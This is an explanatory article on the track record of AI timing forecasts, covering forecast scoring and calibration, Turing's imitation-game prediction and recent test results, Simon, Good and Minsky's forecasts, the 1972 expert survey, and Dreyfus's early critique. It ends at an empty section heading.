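# How confident predictions about the arrival of AI have fared

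## What counts as a prediction about AI and how it is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes human intelligence, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or driving a car. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing estimated how well machines would pass for human in typed conversation by 2000. Researchers, philosophers, journalists and company leaders have made forecasts about AI ever since, ranging from "just around the corner" to "impossible". *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2018 the research project AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

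Some predictions give no date. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A statement passes their test if people who accept it should expect to see different things from people who reject it. The law of conservation of energy passes because it implies that every perpetual motion machine will fail.

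### Four kinds of claim

A timing forecast gives a date for when AI will have a stated capability. If the capability is clearly defined, this is the easiest kind of prediction to check, because anyone can see whether AI has the capability when the date comes.

A method forecast is a prediction about which technical approach will or will not produce machine intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues mention the proposal to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, and the claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Another method forecast is the view that machine intelligence needs a formal mathematical theory from which engineers could derive a design and prove how it will behave. Much of the argument about method has been between supporters of symbolic AI and supporters of neural networks.

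Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons with them using rules that people write. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a program can conclude that Ann is Carl's grandparent. A symbolic chess program searches through sequences of legal moves and picks the one that a hand-written formula rates best. Anyone can trace how such a program reached its answer, but somebody has to write down everything it needs to know. In the 1980s, companies used this approach in "expert systems", which stored specialists' knowledge as rules. One of them, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts.

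A neural network learns from examples. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. During training, the network produces an output for an example, such as a photograph. A training procedure compares that output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to any error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned, though in a form that people find hard to read. The language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals are neural networks whose basic training is to predict the next piece of a text.

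An impossibility claim denies that any machine will ever do a certain thing. The passing of time can never prove such a claim, but one working machine would refute it, so it matters a great deal what would count as a counterexample, and this is often unclear. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem makes AI impossible. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas held that people can see that the sentence is true. Armstrong and colleagues object that the argument sets no limit on what an actual machine could do. They extract a weaker claim that evidence could count for or against, namely that advanced AIs will have trouble with self-reference. This claim is more likely to be true than Lucas's, but it rules out much less, and he might well have rejected it.

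The fourth kind of claim is about effects on jobs or the economy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it) from when people widely use it, and from when it measurably affects productivity or employment. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. That lag may be a poor guide to software, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right.

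Forecasters often combine several of these claims. Someone who predicts that larger neural networks will do all office work by 2030 and leave millions of people unemployed has made forecasts about method, timing and employment, any of which could prove wrong even if the others were right.

### HLMI, AGI and the effect of a definition

A predicted date means little without an exact definition of what should happen by then. Surveys of researchers commonly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say that HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers, collected in late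 2023, gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so 2047 is not a predicted arrival date.

The survey also contained a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, sixty-nine years later than for HLMI. The gap is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that respondents considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering about full automation. Some respondents may also have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the instructions.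 The way a question is framed may therefore affect the forecast as much as the definition it uses.

An easier target also doesn't reliably produce an earlier date. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. Researchers asked about the stricter target of "every task" in 2016 had given 2058. When Zhang and colleagues put the strict wording to 49 of the 2016 respondents, the date was 2076, later than for the easier target, as one would expect, but it is hard to conclude much from such a small group.

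Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Another definition, described by Sarma and colleagues, compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Other definitions are based on the ability to automate AI research. Even HLMI, the more exact term, is not always defined the same way. The 2023 survey defined it as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but Sarma and colleagues present that survey's HLMI figure with a weaker definition from an older survey, machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human.

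### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Resolution means deciding, by criteria fixed in advance, whether a forecast came true. Good criteria pass the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without first asking what it meant. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use this term in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. "Will this country become a nuclear power?" fails the test, but their own question passes, or nearly passes, because it required an official declaration and at least one verifiable test explosion.

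The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the public said 2037. METR's measurements can show which group was closest.

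Fixed criteria can be harsh on near misses. On a yes-or-no question, a prediction that an event will happen by 7 July fails if the event happens on 14 July, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues prefer to work with probabilities across a range of dates. Fixed criteria can also take years to apply. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the others had probably not come due.

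Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and it can be assessed once enough forecasts have resolved. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 72% chance, about 72% of them happen. The polling analysts at FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, which she lost. But *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) points out that calibrated 72% forecasts have to be wrong about 28% of the time. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing much, for example by giving a 50% chance of heads before every toss of a fair coin.

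The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. In its common form the Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_t$ is the stated probability and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose an event happens. A forecaster who gave it 10% scores $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$, and one who gave it 50% scores $(0.5-1)^2 = 0.25$. If the event had not happened, the first would have scored 0.01 and the second 0.25 again. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles all these numbers.)

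Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ but states $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is lowest when $q = p$. Someone who believes the chance is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 if they state 10%, 0.10 if they state 0%, and 0.25 if they state 50%.

This is also why one miss cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. The forecaster who scored 0.81 did much worse on that event, but made the better forecast if the chance really was 10%. Someone who makes ten independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts at 10% has a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the events occur ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). A miss is still some evidence of poor calibration, since the event was five times as likely if the right number was 50% than if it was 10%, but it takes a long series of forecasts to establish it. The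 exception is a forecaster who gives 0% or 100%, because a single contrary outcome is then enough to show poor calibration.

Many subjects have no long series of predictions to score. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue that it may take decades to assess forecasts of US presidential elections, even though these recur every four years. HLMI can arrive for the first time only once. Some philosophers and economists have doubted that a unique event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that the answer depends on which other events it is grouped with. In practice, this means scoring a forecaster's answers to many different questions together, which helps only if the answers do not all rest on the same assumption. A forecaster who wrongly expects neural networks to stall may get ten questions about them wrong,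 and those ten errors are not much more informative than one.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Most past forecasts about AI come without resolution criteria, and many come without a probability. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Some were precise enough to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Others were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that does well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beats people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true varies widely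 depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Missing probabilities make predictions just as hard to score. If half of someone's predictions came true, they were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly calibrated if they gave each one 90%. Words like "likely" and "possibly" can mean a wide range of probabilities. A fair score also depends on how hard the questions were. Brier could compare a weather forecaster's record with how often it rained, but nobody has a comparable frequency for the arrival of machine intelligence. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies went back to check the results.

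In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. The specialists had done better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So it is possible to score long-range forecasts, and sometimes to make them with some skill. But these questions were about things that change slowly and have a past record to draw on, so they are a poor match for most questions about AI.

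The meaning or wording of some well-known forecasts is disputed. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the next sentence, he said that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. This may be too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better, so the context softens Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines. Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, denied having said a much-quoted line from 1970.

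Cautious forecasts from the same years get less attention. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a period in which people and computers would think in partnership, before machines could do much thinking alone. He estimated that this period would last 15 years, but said it might be 10 or 500. People who argue that long-range forecasting works tend to list predictions that look prescient, while those who disagree tend to list failures. Checking a set of famous predictions, however carefully, therefore cannot establish the failure rate of AI forecasts in general.

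## The founders' forecasts, 1950 to 1972

### Turing's imitation game

Turing's forecast included a date and a number, so it is easier to check than most later ones. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and must decide which is which. The computer tries to mislead the interrogator, and the person tries to help. Turing believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. The computer would need storage for about $10^9$ binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

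This is a modest target, because a computer could meet it and still lose seven games in ten. Turing also offered a harder standard, under which the computer must fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, argues that readers often misunderstand the role of the man and woman, whose game sets the score that the computer has to match.

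Turing admitted that he had little positive argument to offer. What he had was mostly arithmetic. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits. He favoured the low end, supposed that most of it held visual memories, and guessed that $10^9$ would be enough for the game. Engineers could already build a store of $10^7$, and the parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce

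$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

digits, if they never threw anything away. The calculation takes the fifty years as given, so it shows only that the job was not absurdly large.

Turing wanted a faster way, and proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. Turing also wanted to allow for a machine that worked but that its engineers could not explain, because they had built it largely by experiment. So he evidently did not think that machine intelligence had to wait for a formal theory. He justified publishing a guess by writing that conjectures suggest useful lines of research. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, remembered the paper as propaganda that Turing wrote quickly and read aloud with a giggle.

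Turing wrote that the only satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. No computer had passed by then. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4, given the instructions that worked best, passed for human in 49.7% of online games. In a controlled test the next year, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported 54%, against 67% for real people. But each interrogator in the controlled test talked to only one player, which is easier for the computer because an interrogator with nobody to compare it with can call everyone human.

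Tests of Turing's three-player version followed in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 five-minute games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Some of the language models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others got only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the computer for the human, which must be at least 30% to meet Turing's forecast.

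| System | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA (rule-based chatbot from the 1960s) | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games overall, so interrogators were right 27% of the time. When Jones and Bergen tripled the length of the games to fifteen minutes, the newer GPT-5 still won 59%. Turing's forecast therefore came true about 25 years late.

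ELIZA, which follows a few hand-written rules, came within three points of Turing's mark among the online participants. This suggests that he set the mark too low to show much. But some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic and they didn't think an AI would be. People in 2000 had no polite chatbots to compare it with, so ELIZA might have done worse then.

It is also doubtful that the winning models showed what Turing had in mind. He imagined interrogators asking for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In the 2025 games, 61% of conversations included small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models were winning because they made mistakes as a human would. Turing may have anticipated this, though. In his sample dialogue, the player pauses for thirty seconds over an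 addition and then gets it wrong by 100.

Turing's storage estimate looks far too low compared with the models that have passed his test. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, so even at one binary digit per weight it would need four hundred times the storage he estimated. A much smaller program might be able to pass, but nobody has yet demonstrated one.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon made his best-known dated predictions in November 1957, at a banquet in Pittsburgh for operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production schedules. He had written the talk with his colleague Allen Newell. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) predicted four developments within ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would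 write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

Simon and Newell began by distinguishing two kinds of problem. A well-structured problem can be stated in numbers and has a known method of solution. Most problems executives face are ill-structured, such as how to word a sick-leave policy, and people handle them with judgment and intuition. Simon and Newell thought that judgment and intuition consisted largely of heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search for an answer without guaranteeing one. If so, a programmer could write those heuristics into a computer program.

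Simon acknowledged that the evidence was thin. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the speech, in which he warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a third designed small electric motors. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint. The best-described example was Simon and Newell's own Logic Theorist, written with J. C. Shaw, which searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Its makers proudly named it as a co-author, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a student project page at Swarthmore College, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish a paper co-written by a machine.

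The chess prediction had not come true by its 1967 deadline. It more or less came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Better hardware contributed to that result, since the computers of 1997 were vastly more powerful than any Simon had seen when he made the prediction.

The theorem is harder to date, because people disagree about which theorems are important and how much of the work the computer has to do itself. By any reasonable standard it had happened by 2026, nearly sixty years after the deadline, when AI systems proved important conjectures that had long been open.

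The music prediction has no usable test. Critics could still disagree about whether it has come true, and a generous one could have called it half fulfilled when Simon made it, since he mentioned in the same speech that a competent judge had found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting.

The psychology prediction was a forecast about Simon and Newell's own research programme. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, held that a theory of problem solving should predict how well a person will do on a given task and identify the processes involved. A program that solved the task by the same steps a person uses would do both. Psychologists did take up computer models, but most psychological theories have never been programs. The prediction's clause about "qualitative statements" leaves some room for argument, but surely not enough to make it true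 of "most" theories.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected early, complaining in print in 1958. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in *Letter to the Editor*, where they summarised his complaint as a charge that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each point.

Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable of doing any human work within twenty years comes from a separate argument about jobs. He reprinted the essay in 1965, which is why some accounts give the deadline as 1985 instead of 1980. Machines could not do all human work by either date. In the passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in earth-moving, other manual jobs in rough surroundings, face-to-face services and some "nonprogrammed problem solving". He also thought that people would spend more of their time maintaining the systems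 that did the daily work. His list has held up better than his twenty-year forecast, at least for manual work, which has proved very hard to automate outside factories.

### Why chess looked like the key

The early programs did things that people find difficult. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) mentions checkers, chess, geometry theorems and analogy puzzles from IQ tests. It was natural to assume that computers would then manage the things people find easy. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), the British researcher Michie singled out Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned to play like a good county player and far better than Samuel himself. This was strong evidence against the idea that a computer can only give back what its programmer puts in.

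In a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected to find the core of human intellectual behaviour in great chess. They believed that a few principles governed all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply them to everything else. It didn't seem to trouble them that some brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional. Many researchers also expected to work out how people think within a matter of years. Turing had been less sure about starting with chess. He noted that many people favoured it, but said that one could equally give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and he recommended trying both.

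A chess program of the period looked a few moves ahead, scored each position, and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Michie observed that this rule worked in program after program, although nobody had formally justified it. But the number of positions grew rapidly with each extra move. If every position allows thirty moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has to score 810,000 positions, and one that looks ten moves ahead has to score about 590 trillion. Michie called this combinatorial explosion the natural enemy of the AI researcher. Because of it, a method could do well on a small problem and be useless on a slightly larger one, so early successes were a poor guide to the rate of progress.

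Michie also explained why seemingly easy tasks were hard. After a lifetime of practice, everyone is a grandmaster at walking around a room or putting objects together, and has forgotten learning how. The computer aboard the Apollo spacecraft could fly to the Moon and back because its programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. A trip to the tobacconist would have been much harder, Michie wrote, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

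The prediction about chess eventually came true when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and its victory did not bring the broader abilities that had made chess seem worth predicting, such as running an office or holding a conversation.

### Good's moving date

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good made at least four forecasts, which Muehlhauser has traced to the originals. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. The guess was conditional on someone building it within a hundred years, which Good thought more likely than not. Good expected that people could then have the machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow.

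In 1962 Good put the date of the intelligence explosion at 1978 and the cost at $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million or so were in human form, so most of the difficulty must lie in the earlier stages. He therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a little more.

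By 1965 Good was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 Good put the date at around 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than the estimate Good had given eight years earlier, in 1962. Nobody had built such a machine by 2004, the end of Good's last range, and none exists in 2026.

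Good at least stated his uncertainty. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, his 1965 forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, not much worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. His biological argument is weaker. Evolution's timetable may indicate which step was hardest for evolution, but an engineer can't learn from it how to build a lizard, and Good offered no evidence that anyone was close.

### What Minsky said and what *Life* printed

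Marvin Minsky was 33 when he said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". They had not done so when he died in 2016, but because he said only that they "may", the prediction was not strictly wrong. He was firmer in 1967, when he said he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. He based this on programs that already played games, learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematical problems and dealt with ordinary language.

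If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and he missed it by a wide margin. His claim about "few compartments of intellect" is much easier to defend in 2026, when AI systems write software and prove theorems, but that is two generations after he made it.

A far more extreme forecast is usually attributed to Minsky. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

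Minsky immediately denied it in a long rebuttal, and he called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach claimed that the robot, given the right equipment, could explore the Moon for months without direction from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

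Minsky's account of what he did believe in 1970 is less well supported. In the 1997 interview he recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this is from 1981. McCarthy's own version first appears in 1977, when he told a reporter that building such a system needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years.

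A range that wide is almost impossible to get wrong, and it may reflect what McCarthy had learned since the 1960s. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 2006 McCarthy said that the field's founding workshop, held at Dartmouth in 1956, had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser's guess that McCarthy started out about as hopeful as Simon and Minsky seems right.

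### Shannon, Pierce and the 1961 panel

Some people who knew the subject well were unconvinced at the time. In 1961 John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Labs, opened a lecture on the limits of computers by saying he was no expert on them. McCarthy, who was an expert, replied that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it ignored how fast computers were changing. Pierce answered McCarthy's points one by one and said he was not at all converted.

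Minsky then said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. (A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) He was also willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. Minsky gave no dates for these predictions. Pierce called them nice bets and asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

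Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had been at the Dartmouth workshop, took part in the same discussion. A friend had placed him a little left of centre on a chart of computer scientists that ran from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules, on the right, to those who thought computers could nearly think, on the left. Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain exactly, but someone would first have to describe the brain exactly, and nobody could. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which many components share each function and no single component has an easily described job. He thought such a machine might be very difficult to invent.

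Two years later, in an article that compared three approaches to AI, Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. He thought machines that outsmarted people and took over were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He also warned that technological prophecies are usually too conservative, because people assume linear progress when it is exponential. Shannon gave no date for human-level machines, so his cautious forecast is no easier to check than Minsky's optimistic one. But he based his caution on a real and specific obstacle, the lack of any exact description of what the brain does.

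Muehlhauser tried to imagine whether he could have told who was right if he had studied the field as an outsider at the time. He thinks he might well have believed people like Simon and Minsky if he had read for fewer than fifteen hours and talked mostly with them. With more than forty hours of reading, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long reply to Simon and his colleagues. Muehlhauser acknowledges that this is a guess made with hindsight, but Pierce's example shows that a non-expert could disagree with the experts.

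### The survey of 1972

Most early papers on AI said nothing about when human-level machines would arrive, so a few talkative founders may have given a false impression of what the field believed. The first real check came in 1972, with an opinion poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Michie published the results. Asked when a computer system would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

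The 27% who expected such a system by 1992 were wrong. None existed by 2022 either, fifty years after the survey, so 59% of respondents were too optimistic. The remaining 42% were right that it would take more than fifty years. Nobody asked respondents how confident they were, so their calibration can't be judged. The middle group's answers are also less precise than they look. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* counts 63 answers in Michie's results and finds no sign that respondents could choose anything between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected success in 30 years would have had to round up or down.

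Still, only about a quarter of these specialists shared the kind of timetable the period is famous for. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers did not simply predict "twenty years" every year after the Dartmouth workshop. The poll can't show what they thought in 1957, when Simon gave his speech, and by 1972 they had seen several deadlines pass. Machine translation in particular had been what Michie called "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". Public statements also tend to be more optimistic than survey answers, since people with an exciting forecast have more reason to announce it.

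The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie thought that primitive but complete working models of an intelligent system were "not very far off", but declined to say how long it would take to bring them near the human level. He wrote that such predictions had no objective basis, so he could only sample opinion. Muehlhauser found no other survey that put the question to experts until 2005.

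## Early critics: Dreyfus and Lighthill

The best-known early critics of AI came from outside the field. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book against AI in 1961, arguing that Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence. Lucas used the theorem in the same way that year. Muehlhauser points out that Taube never answers the obvious objection that if a human brain can be intelligent without violating the theorem, it is unclear why a machine could not. Taube also seems to argue that machines cannot learn, but then admits that some programs had already learned to play games such as checkers.

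Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a much better case. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate its AI research led by Newell and Simon. Paul Armer of RAND thought he was getting an impartial critic. The Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* reports that Armer held the report back before deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason not to publish. The report came out in December 1965, and Dreyfus expanded it into the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

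### Early success, then stagnation

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern he saw across the field. A program would do something impressive on an easy task, researchers would become optimistic, and then progress would slow or stop.

Dreyfus's clearest case was translation. Anthony Oettinger built the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation. They learned mainly that grammar and meaning were far more complicated than anyone had expected, and by 1963 Oettinger considered the outlook grim. Herbert Gelernter's program proved school geometry theorems in 1959. A year later Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but no machine was doing so by then. Newell, Shaw and Simon's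 chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and Dreyfus could find no improvement after that.

Researchers called each result a step towards the goal. Dreyfus replied that the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards reaching the Moon. The comparison is fair only if the hard tasks need different methods rather than more of the same, so Dreyfus looked at how people do them.

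### What people do that the programs did not

Dreyfus called one human ability fringe consciousness, which means being influenced by things one isn't attending to. A chess player in one of Newell and Simon's studies began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then worked through possible moves one at a time. Players consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so this player can hardly have checked everything on the board first. Dreyfus thought that the whole position had made one area look interesting. He called this "zeroing in" and the later step-by-step work "counting out", which was the only one of the two that programs could do.

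People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon sorted a program's twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones to help it plan solutions to logic problems. Dreyfus objected that the programmers had supplied the insight themselves before the program started.

The third ability was ambiguity tolerance. Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, readers come to the sentence "The box was in the pen." They know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, since nobody could list all the facts that people know. Dreyfus added that people make a meaning only as exact as the situation requires. For example, "Stand near me" means a different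 distance when said to a child in a crowd than when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

Newell and Simon answered this kind of evidence with their General Problem Solver, a program that worked by reducing the difference between its current position and its goal. They compared its steps with what a person said aloud while solving the same problem, and the two matched with five exceptions. Where the person had not mentioned a step, Newell and Simon suggested that it might have happened unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that they were assuming what they needed to show. A computer can calculate step by step how a chemical solution reaches equilibrium, he said, but the liquid does not get there by solving equations. Likewise, even a perfect digital simulation of a brain would not show that the brain works in digital steps. This seems right, but it is an argument about how people think, and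 a machine might get the same results in another way.

### How far the claim went

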